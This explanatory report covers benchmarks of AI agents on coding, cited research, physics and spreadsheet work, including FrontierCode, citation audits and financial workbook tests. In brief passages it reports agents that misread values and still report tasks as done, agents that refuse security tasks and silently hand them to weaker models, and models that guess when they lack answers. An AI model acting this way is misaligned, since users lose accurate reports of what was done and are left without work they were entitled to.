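Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Agents also receive the project's general guidelines on testing and style, as a new human contributor would.

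FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs tests, which a language model can adapt if the agent chose different names or wording |
| Does the rest of the project still work and meet its formatting rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | Runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail |
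| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | Limits the files and the number of lines it may change |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | Has a language model review it against the maintainer's written criteria |

The third check is for empty tests, which pass whether or not the code has the error they are meant to detect. If the shop's agent writes a test for delivery tax, that test should fail on the old code, which has the error.

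The maintainer marks each requirement as blocking or non-blocking. An attempt that fails any blocking requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many non-blocking requirements it meets. To test the grading, the task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If the bad solution passes or the valid one fails, the author revises the requirements.

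### One warning, two routes

In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. A user would see the same text as with the correct solution, and an ordinary test of the output would pass.

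The maintainer still made this a blocking failure. It causes no bug now, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will appear on the screen.

A score of zero may be too harsh for this work. A maintainer who spotted the problem could explain it in one sentence, and the agent could probably fix it in a minute. Another maintainer might have accepted the code, given how often METR's reviewers rejected human code that their own projects had merged. Cognition hasn't published a score for human programmers, so nobody knows how often they would fail the same requirements. FrontierCode is best understood as a measure of how often an agent's first attempt needs no essential correction, and plenty of useful work does need one.

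### From 13 percent to 46 percent, on different tasks

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3 percent. The same model can therefore look much more or less reliable depending on which tasks the reported score covers.

Cognition released version 2.0 in October. It added security patches and work to make programs faster, and drew on 55 percent more projects. Compared with version 1.1, the official solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines on average. Cognition's own results show how much the harder tasks spread the models out:

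| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the older version of the benchmark and 28 on the newer one. A firm that tries several agents on small fixes could easily conclude that they perform about equally well, then find large differences on bigger jobs. Gemini 4 Argon scored low here but leads Vals AI's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, so an agent's results in one profession may not predict its results in another.

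Artificial Analysis independently ran all 132 tasks in version 2.0 three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 46 percent, almost the same as in Cognition's run, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, nearly nine percentage points more than in Cognition's run. Artificial Analysis ran the models with its own software and may have used a later release of the DeepSeek model, either of which could explain the difference.

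An attempt scores between 70 and 100 percent if it passes every blocking check and zero otherwise, so the average score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5's average of 46 percent means that it passed all the blocking checks in between 46 percent of attempts, if each of those earned full marks, and 66 percent, if each earned only 70. Most of the other attempts contained something a maintainer would refuse to merge, although attempts that ran out of time or copied a published solution also score zero.

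The figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Claude Fable 5.2, but newer models are not always better at coding. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities and none on the coding index. The coding index equally weights FrontierCode, terminal tasks and questions about existing code, so a gain in one could offset a loss in another.

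The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on the coding index because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. This matters for delegation because a programmer who did not write the code may rely on the agent to explain it, and an incomplete explanation can make a faulty change look sound.

### The bug the reviewer can't see

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but that an agent could infer from the task and the code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, a thorough agent fixes both. In the online shop, that would mean correcting the tax on refunds as well as on purchases.

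A pull request makes such omissions hard to notice because it displays the lines that changed, and the second bug is in lines the agent left unchanged. To see what the agent failed to do, the reviewer has to know the rest of the program. Automated tests will help only if someone has already written one for refunds.

A program can do everything its users want and still have a security flaw that an attacker can exploit. Cognition audited all of version 2.0 more strictly than the first version, and says strict auditing matters more for security tasks because exploits often depend on small details. During the audits, an agent found a vulnerability in human-written code that one project had already merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people confirmed it. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's official solution differs from the code the project had accepted,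 and its reviews often found cases that the original code had overlooked. Agents' code should therefore be compared with the code people actually produce, which also has flaws.

Artificial Analysis notes that models and their providers often refuse security tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some coding agents then switch to another model, often a less capable one, which finishes the task. A firm that chose an agent for its high scores may therefore get a weaker model for its most sensitive work.

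### Private code and ordinary use

Open-source projects are convenient for research because anyone can read them, but a model may therefore have seen the code, or even the solution, during training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code licensed from private companies. Its tasks include work on billing, tax calculation and moving customers to a new system, and the agent has to learn each company's rules from the code. The best performer, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code, resolved 38.8 percent of the tasks.

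The test has only ten tasks. Specific Labs made eight attempts at each task with each of eight combinations of model and software, for 640 attempts in total. The best combination succeeded in 31 of its 80 attempts, and one or two unusually hard tasks could change that score substantially. The result still suggests that strong performance on public code may not fully carry over to a company's own systems, where mistakes in billing or tax have immediate consequences.

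In ordinary use, people guide a coding agent over several prompts rather than handing over a task once and grading the result. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a 2026 dataset of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, in which users correct their agents substantially and sessions often differ from benchmark tasks. This is consistent with Claude Code records, in which a typical session has about four user prompts.

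As on the office benchmarks, scoring a single attempt understates what an agent can achieve when a person corrects its mistakes. Some of the quality of the finished code comes from those corrections, so it makes the agent look more capable than it is alone. An agent that needs three corrections may still be worth using, but the programmer has to be available to make them and know enough to see that they are needed.

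Some practitioners now let agents work unattended for much longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Claude Fable 5, Cognition's Silas Alberti says the biggest change was how long the model could work without help, and he describes giving it tasks before going to bed. It scored about 30 percent on the hardest part of FrontierCode, compared with around 10 percent for the previous Opus model. Alberti's team at first suspected a bug in the result but later found it consistent with their own use of the model.

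This is one person's account, in promotional material from a company that sells coding agents and employs people who are unusually good at directing them. Still, if an agent works overnight on a branch and fails, the programmer loses only the cost of the run and can discard the code in the morning. A 30 percent success rate may therefore be good enough, provided that she can tell which runs succeeded and that the agent had no access to the live system.

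## How reliable is delegated research?

AI agents now correctly complete nearly all well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, and one supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades. They are less reliable when they report on existing evidence. Nearly all the sources they cite exist, but in a 2026 audit of biomedical agents, about one citation in six did not support the claim it was cited for.

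People delegate three kinds of research to agents: finding and summarising sources, writing reports that cite them, and obtaining new scientific or mathematical results. Summaries and reports have to accurately represent what other people have found, while new results have to be correct.

### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how such agents work. The agent turns the question into search queries, reads some of the results, identifies what is still missing and searches again. It then writes several pages with citations. Each step can fail in its own way:

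| Step | What can go wrong | What the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The agent looks for "missed appointments" and never finds the trials that say "non-attendance" | Nothing, because the report doesn't mention those trials |
| Selecting | It prefers a reminder company's web page to a randomised trial | A weak source |
| Reading | It misses that a trial covered only dental patients | A real source with a narrower finding |
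| Citing | It says that reminders save money and cites a trial that measured only attendance | A real source that doesn't deal with cost |

The model may also write a reference from memory instead of from a page the agent has opened, which is probably how many invented references arise. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, invented 35 of the 176 citations in its literature reviews on mental health. The share was 6 percent for major depression but 28 percent for binge eating disorder. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, an article's permanent identifier, for 33 of the invented citations. Of those DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a working link is weak evidence that a reference is correct.

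*ReportBench* (2025) found two kinds of citation failure in agents' reports. One report described a system for counting bus passengers and cited a web address that did not exist. In another, OpenAI's Deep Research credited work to a researcher who had published on the subject but whose paper was not among the report's references.

### Invented, unsupported and missing sources

Checking only whether sources exist can make a report look much more reliable than it is. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked whether 4,863 citations by biomedical agents pointed to real sources and whether those sources supported the claims. About 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7 percent, were invented. Of the citations to real sources, 15.9 percent did not support the claim. A report with 40 citations would contain about six such citations on average, and usually no invented source. The agents were working on unsolved research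 questions, for which direct support may be scarce, so unsupported claims could be less common on settled topics.

Some models invented sources more often than others. More than 99 percent of the sources cited by Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7 percent for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 mostly invented clinical trial registration numbers, which it produced from its training rather than from a search.

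Other benchmarks of research agents test whether sources support the claims, but not whether the cited web addresses exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark, DRBench, in which the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The paper also describes a system with about 85 percent citation precision, whose errors were mainly inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources did not make. In DRACO, a 2026 test built on 100 requests from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. DRACO uses grading lists, so its scores are not shares of correct citations and can't be compared directly with DRBench's.

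These audits start from the citations in the report, so they can't reveal a source that the agent missed. To measure omissions, a researcher needs an independent list of what the report should have cited, and experts may disagree about that list. Other work suggests that omissions are common. None of the legal tools in Vals AI's test, for example, found all three disclaimers in a single contract, and an agent that searches the web has far more places to miss something.

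Delegated research can mislead by omission even when every citation is accurate. Suppose ten trials have tested reminders, and six found a benefit while four found none. An agent that finds only the six can describe each one accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources contradict each other. A log of the agent's searches is not enough because it doesn't show which source supports which claim. Such links would let the hospital find unsupported claims much faster, but they would not help with the four missing trials.

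### How often models guess

If a search finds nothing, the agent can say so or fill the gap from memory. Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual recall to measure the tendency to fill the gap. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50 percent, although it got only 20 percent of all the questions wrong.

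| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The Claude models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort. The exact rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). The approximate figures follow from the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

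In November, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, but it usually guessed when it didn't have the answer. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly but hardly ever gave a wrong answer. That may suit a researcher better, since she can see which questions were left blank and look further.

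These rates don't directly apply to delegated research, where the agent can look things up. On the Harvey legal test, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort rarely hallucinated, perhaps because it could work from the documents. But how well a model searches also depends on what it already knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that thinks MCP means "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

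### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the welfare system. The government had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for it. Newsday reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, warned about errors in the report.

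*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for the government that contained three academic references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A corrected version, posted on the department's website on 3 October, removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, to help create the report. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025).

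Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations". If that is true, the findings never depended on the dozen references the firm deleted, so those footnotes were not a good reason to trust the first version.

Deloitte's disclosure doesn't show how much of the work the firm delegated, so the case is better evidence of how well people check such work than of how reliable agents are. Neither the firm nor its client caught the fabrications. An outside specialist found them, much as opposing lawyers often find invented cases in court filings. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a similar problem in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

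### Invented references in scientific papers

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the identifier in a large medical database, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The researchers did not check the roughly 28 million references with neither identifier, where fabrications may be more common.

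*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a different method on a similar number of papers from several fields. It searches databases for the title of each reference and counts those with no match. Typing errors and obscure sources left some references unmatched long before language models existed, so the study treats only the increase over that earlier level as a sign of AI. Most of the increase came from papers with a small fraction of unmatched references, rather than from a few papers with many. Rates were higher for authors working alone or in small teams, and in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI. This pattern makes AI a likely cause, but the method can't establish where any single reference came from.

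Smaller counts show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference. Researchers who publish at these conferences work on language models or in closely related areas, and presumably know that such models invent references.

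Automated searches also raise many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed that only 30, in 14 papers, were invented. One of these had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. At the main computing education conference in the study, confirmed inventions rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

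*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how wrong an unchecked count of phantom citations can be. Its first version reported that 17.0 percent of citations in 50 survey papers on AI could not be matched to an existing work. The researchers withdrew the figure after a reader's question prompted them to re-examine the data. When their software extracted references from PDF files, lost spaces corrupted real identifiers, and the software mistook fragments of tables for references.

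As with the court cases, even the reliable counts don't give an error rate for agents, and they cover only sources that don't exist. If the biomedical audit is representative, real sources that don't support the claim are a much larger problem in AI-written work, and a database search can't detect that mismatch.

### Fifty physics problems

The clearest evidence on new results comes from calculations whose answers experts had already worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Many adapt a published calculation to new conditions. One is to find the four-dimensional counterpart of a paper's result on black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. An author of that paper needed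 about a day to rework the equations and solve them numerically.

Agents worked without hints, could search the web and run code, and had to return numbers that were hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each agent tried the set only once, so Astra's long-run success rate on such problems could plausibly be nearer 90 percent.

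Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also used experts to re-grade physics tests and found broken evaluations. People look again when the expert and the agent disagree, so an error that both made would go unnoticed. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

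The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The weaker agents also made mistakes much like those in literature reports. Gemini and GLM found the right paper for the black-hole problem but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. It did not make that mistake without web access.

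*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce and extend published derivations, notes that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid. This may not matter to an engineer who needs only the number, but a physicist who wants to build on the derivation has to read it.

Chandra and colleagues also stress how much of physics comes before the calculation: choosing a worthwhile question, making it calculable, and replacing it with a simpler one if it proves too hard. Their impression from experience, which they can't quantify, is that current agents are poor at changing direction in this way and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

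### A new algorithm for an old problem

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins all the towns in a region. The fastest known method that made no random choices took very slightly more than linear time (time proportional to the size of the network). Whether such a method could reach linear time had been an open question for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled it in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

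Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers who say the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The gain in speed is small, but the problem was hard enough that Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

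The agent did the part that people had been unable to do, and experts made the result usable by others. One success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because failed attempts seldom become papers. But it does show that delegation can work for a problem whose answer nobody knew, if someone can check the argument.

A computer can do some of that checking. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. It came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the accompanying paper almost impossible to read without AI help. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her remark that the paper's citations were "often irrelevant and confusing". Such citations would be a serious defect in a survey of evidence, but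 the proof doesn't depend on them.

### Checking a proof and checking a survey

A proof is safer to delegate than a survey because it contains everything that makes it correct, so a careful reader or Lean can find a missing step. A survey's correctness depends partly on evidence outside it. The hospital could find a missing trial only by repeating much of the work it delegated, as with omissions from a legal memo.

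Checking can also make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent finds a valid proof in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After five attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent, and a checker can identify it. If half of the agent's surveys are sound but a client can't tell which, the client has only a 50 percent chance of choosing a good one, even from five. Real attempts are seldom independent, as the physics problem that no agent solved suggests, but checking several attempts still helps whenever the results vary.

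Still, a result that can be checked may not have been. Chandra and colleagues knew the answers in advance, but a physicist with a new problem does not. At Astra's success rate, one answer in 50 would be wrong, and she would not know which. She could repeat the calculation by another method or test it on a special case with a known answer. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to make sure that this statement is the one they wanted to prove.

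A client can also make a survey easier to check. The hospital could require the agent to list its search terms, the databases it used and every trial it excluded, and to quote a passage from the source beside each claim. An employee could then compare the claims with the passages and run a few searches with different terms. If a search for "non-attendance" finds a large trial that the report doesn't mention, the hospital knows the agent's search was too narrow. If the new searches find nothing more, the hospital has some reason to trust the report, though much less than a checked proof would give.

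## How reliable is delegated spreadsheet and financial work?

AI agents now answer most self-contained questions about spreadsheets correctly, but they seldom build a financial workbook that a professional could use without changes. In one test where agents built such workbooks from scratch, the best agent passed 16 percent of the assignments. People make many spreadsheet mistakes too. In a July 2026 comparison, the best agent scored higher than the average finance student but lower than every senior analyst.

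### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) notes that errors are common in human-made spreadsheets, citing two reviews by the researcher Raymond Panko. An error rate can measure the share of cells with errors or the share of files with errors, and the two can differ as much as a criterion pass rate and an all-pass rate. If each formula in a 100-formula workbook independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the workbook has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error.

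A spreadsheet can also cause harm even when all its numbers are correct. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that during Barclays' 2008 purchase of assets from Lehman Brothers, an unclear spreadsheet led a junior associate to commit the bank to 179 assets it had not meant to buy.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, tested people and agents on the same work. Their benchmark, GAUGE, has 196 assignments drawn from 1,001 workbooks that practising analysts built for commercial use. Each assignment provides three years of a company's accounts and requires a complete valuation workbook, a short investment memo and a file of sourced assumptions. A score of 60 means the work meets every requirement at a basic professional level. Structural failures, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance or forecasts typed in as fixed numbers, cap the score.

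| | Average score | Completed workbooks with a structural failure | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 17% | 200 minutes |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 55% | 243 minutes |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 74% | 273 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 agents | 53.4 | 10% | 20 minutes |

The failure rates are for whole files and cover only eight kinds of failure, so the share of files with any error must be at least as high. Fable 5 was more reliable than the senior analysts as measured by these failure rates. Lu and colleagues explain that the checks partly test whether a workbook follows the required format exactly, which is easier for software than for someone building it by hand. Fable 5 lost its points elsewhere, mostly on financial judgement.

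The agents had at most 30 minutes and the people had no time limit, so the comparison may understate what agents could do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

### From a request to a finished workbook

To answer a request about a workbook, an agent has to find the right data, understand the layout, write formulas, keep the links between sheets intact and present the result. Finding the data can be hard because colleagues rarely say where it is. GDP.xlsx consists of 70 requests that professionals wrote about whole workbooks and data files, and 58 of them never use the word "tab" or "sheet". In one, a professional asks for the location of a power cabinet whose label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash never looked at the diagram and named a different cabinet from a list.

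A workbook's layout can hold information that its cell values don't. A fill colour may mark a record as invalid, and a filter may hide a row that belongs in the answer. Agents usually load a workbook with code, and the most common method keeps the values but drops the colours, comments and drawings.

A formula must refer to the right cells in the workbook as well as use the right calculation. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill gaps in a bank's financial model. It correctly defined book value per share as total equity divided by the number of shares, but its formula referred to the wrong rows. Because of mistakes like this, only 4.1 percent of the cells it had to fill were right.

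The best agents now have little trouble operating office software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that they score 98 percent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, even when they can only look at screenshots, click and type. With code tools instead, they score about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost. They lose most of the remaining points by misreading a value on the screen, and then usually report the work as done.

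### A total that is right only on the first day

Suppose a manager asks an agent to forecast three months of sales. The price, $10, is in a cell at the top of the sheet. For January and February, the agent writes formulas that multiply the units by that cell. For March, it calculates the result itself and types in 12,000. The manager later raises the price to $12.

| | Units | Contents of the revenue cell | Price of $10 | Price of $12 |
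|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | Units × price | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| February | 1,100 | Units × price | $11,000 | $13,200 |
| March | 1,200 | The number 12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | Sum of the three months | $33,000 | $37,200 |

The total was right when the agent delivered the file, but it is now $2,400 too low, and the spreadsheet shows no warning. Checking the original total with a calculator would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have had to look inside the March cell, or change the price and see whether every month's figure changed.

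Agents are also poor at finding typed-in numbers in other people's work. SpreadsheetBench 2 includes workbooks with ten kinds of planted errors. Where the error was a typed-in number, Opus 4.6 did best of eight models, correcting about 40 percent of the affected cells.

### Questions with one right answer

AA-AnalystAgent tests whether an agent can get a number out of real spreadsheets and documents, such as government reports on healthcare spending. The benchmark has 80 questions from 14 fields, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026). Each agent attempts every question five times, and the main score is the share it gets right all five times. A numerical check and an AI grader compare each answer with a reference answer. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 54 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 62.5 percent, or 50 questions, according to Artificial Analysis'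 *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*.

No model gets more than 71.3 percent of single attempts right. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore fail more than three-quarters of its attempts at the other 30 questions, so running it again would help little. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, is less predictable. It gets 71.0 percent of single attempts right but 91.3 percent of the questions right at least once in five tries, so another attempt often helps if somebody can recognise the correct answer.

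Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten models and found that in 57 percent of them, the agent chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept it to the end. A user who checked only the arithmetic would miss this kind of mistake, because the calculations can be correct.

Scores are much lower when the answer is a list and the agent has to find every item. On GDP.xlsx, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met all the criteria in 38.3 percent of attempts, and the median model in 19.3 percent. One task was to list all tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that the tenant could use. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six correct tenancies and missed three that qualified only through a break clause on another tab. In another case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready for sale when only one was cleared. It also said the workbook didn't show who was handling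 a pending certification, although one tab did.

The scores are low partly because Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built the test by having each professional start from a workflow in which AI models had already failed them. The scores are therefore better evidence of what still goes wrong than of how often an ordinary request fails.

Here too, model rankings depend heavily on the test. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests the research that financial analysts do. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 69.5 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader on AA-AnalystAgent, is 27th with 60.8 percent. Price is also a poor guide to a model's score. Muse Ember scores 63.8 percent and costs 6 cents per test, while Fable 5.2 costs $4.83.

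### Most of the cells right, most of the workbooks wrong

SpreadsheetBench 2 reports scores for cells and files. Financial experts built complete workbooks from sources such as company filings, then removed parts or planted errors, and agents had to restore the original workbooks. Two other experts solved each of the 321 tasks to confirm that it had only one solution. Except for charts, a task counts as complete only if every cell matches the original, including cells the agent should have left alone.

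On the financial models, Opus 4.6 got an average of 89.7 percent of the required cells right but completed only 34 percent of the tasks. This means it got about 84 percent of the required cells right in the files it failed. These tasks require changing about 1,160 cells on average, so a typical failed file probably had well over 100 wrong ones. As in the legal memos, errors cluster, because one bad reference early in a calculation can make all the cells that depend on it wrong.

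Opus 4.6 completed 34.9 percent of the 321 tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues' project website, *SpreadsheetBench*, describes 97 of the tasks as synthetic. These appear to be the simple templates, which also number 97 and on which models did relatively well. Without them, Opus 4.6's score falls to about 27 percent.

These results date from March 2026, and newer systems do better. By September, an agent from WPS, a Chinese maker of office software, had reached 50.9 percent, according to 张 (2026) in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*. WPS has a commercial interest in this result, and its agent may lead partly because it is newer than the models it beat.

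Companies that sell spreadsheet tools report far higher accuracy on small jobs. The first version of SpreadsheetBench uses questions people posted on Excel forums, such as how to extract part of a text from a column. On a verified set of 400, GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 370 answers from its Excel tool as correct, 19 as debatable and 11 as wrong. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25 percent on the same set for an agent from the company GRID. Even at the accuracy these companies report, someone who asked 20 such questions a week should expect one or two wrong or debatable answers.

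On the full set of 912 forum questions, the best agents do roughly as well as people. 新浪网's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026) reports that WPS's agent was the first to beat human experts, scoring 73.5 percent. The benchmark's website had earlier listed a top score of 70.5 percent, so the experts' score is presumably between the two.

### Building a model from scratch

Completing a workbook is easier than designing one, because the structure is already there. In MBABench-2.0, by Poeltl and colleagues, an agent receives the inputs, a set of questions and a guide to the firm's house style, and must design and build the financial model itself. The hardest of the 101 tasks would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook must answer all the questions correctly and break almost none of the quality criteria that apply to it, from a list of 129. The best agent passed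 16 percent of the tasks, and many weaker ones passed none.

Some failures were wrong numbers. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, agents answered all the questions correctly less than 60 percent of the time. One agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another compared a profit figure that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Most such errors came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement rather than arithmetic.

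A missing step can also produce a plausible but wrong result. One task asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027. In this case, Excel's standard function for discounting future cash would give the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the answer would be about 5 percent too low.

### A right number from a wrong method

An agent can also reach the right number in the wrong way. Suppose a company spends $100 a day on cleaning. An agent that divides the annual cost of $36,500 by 12 charges $3,041.67 to every month. The total for the year is right, but January should be $3,100 and February $2,800. An owner who needs only the annual figure is unaffected, but a treasurer who uses the workbook to check that there is enough cash for each month's bills has the wrong figure for every month.

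A test that checks only the final answer would pass this workbook if the question were about the year. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt et al., 2026) therefore grades the steps as well. Its 928 questions come with more than 15,000 criteria, such as whether the agent used the right company, period, definition and adjustment. In its tests, a correct final answer was a useful but imperfect sign of a correct method. Once agents had tools for the arithmetic, most of the remaining failures came from finding the data and setting up the calculation.

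### A workbook that nobody else can maintain

A workbook with correct numbers and a correct method can still be hard for a colleague to use, so MBABench-2.0 checks whether someone else could read, change and audit it. For example, one labelled date should control the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a planned deal by changing a single cell. Agents often hardcoded the timeline to a particular period instead, and many wrote long, nested formulas that are hard to follow.

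Professional modellers have conventions to prevent these problems. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026), a site where people vote between two AI-made workbooks without knowing which models made them, draws on one called "one row, one formula". If every month in a row uses the same formula, a reviewer can check one cell and trust the rest. The typed-in March figure breaks this rule, and software can detect that.

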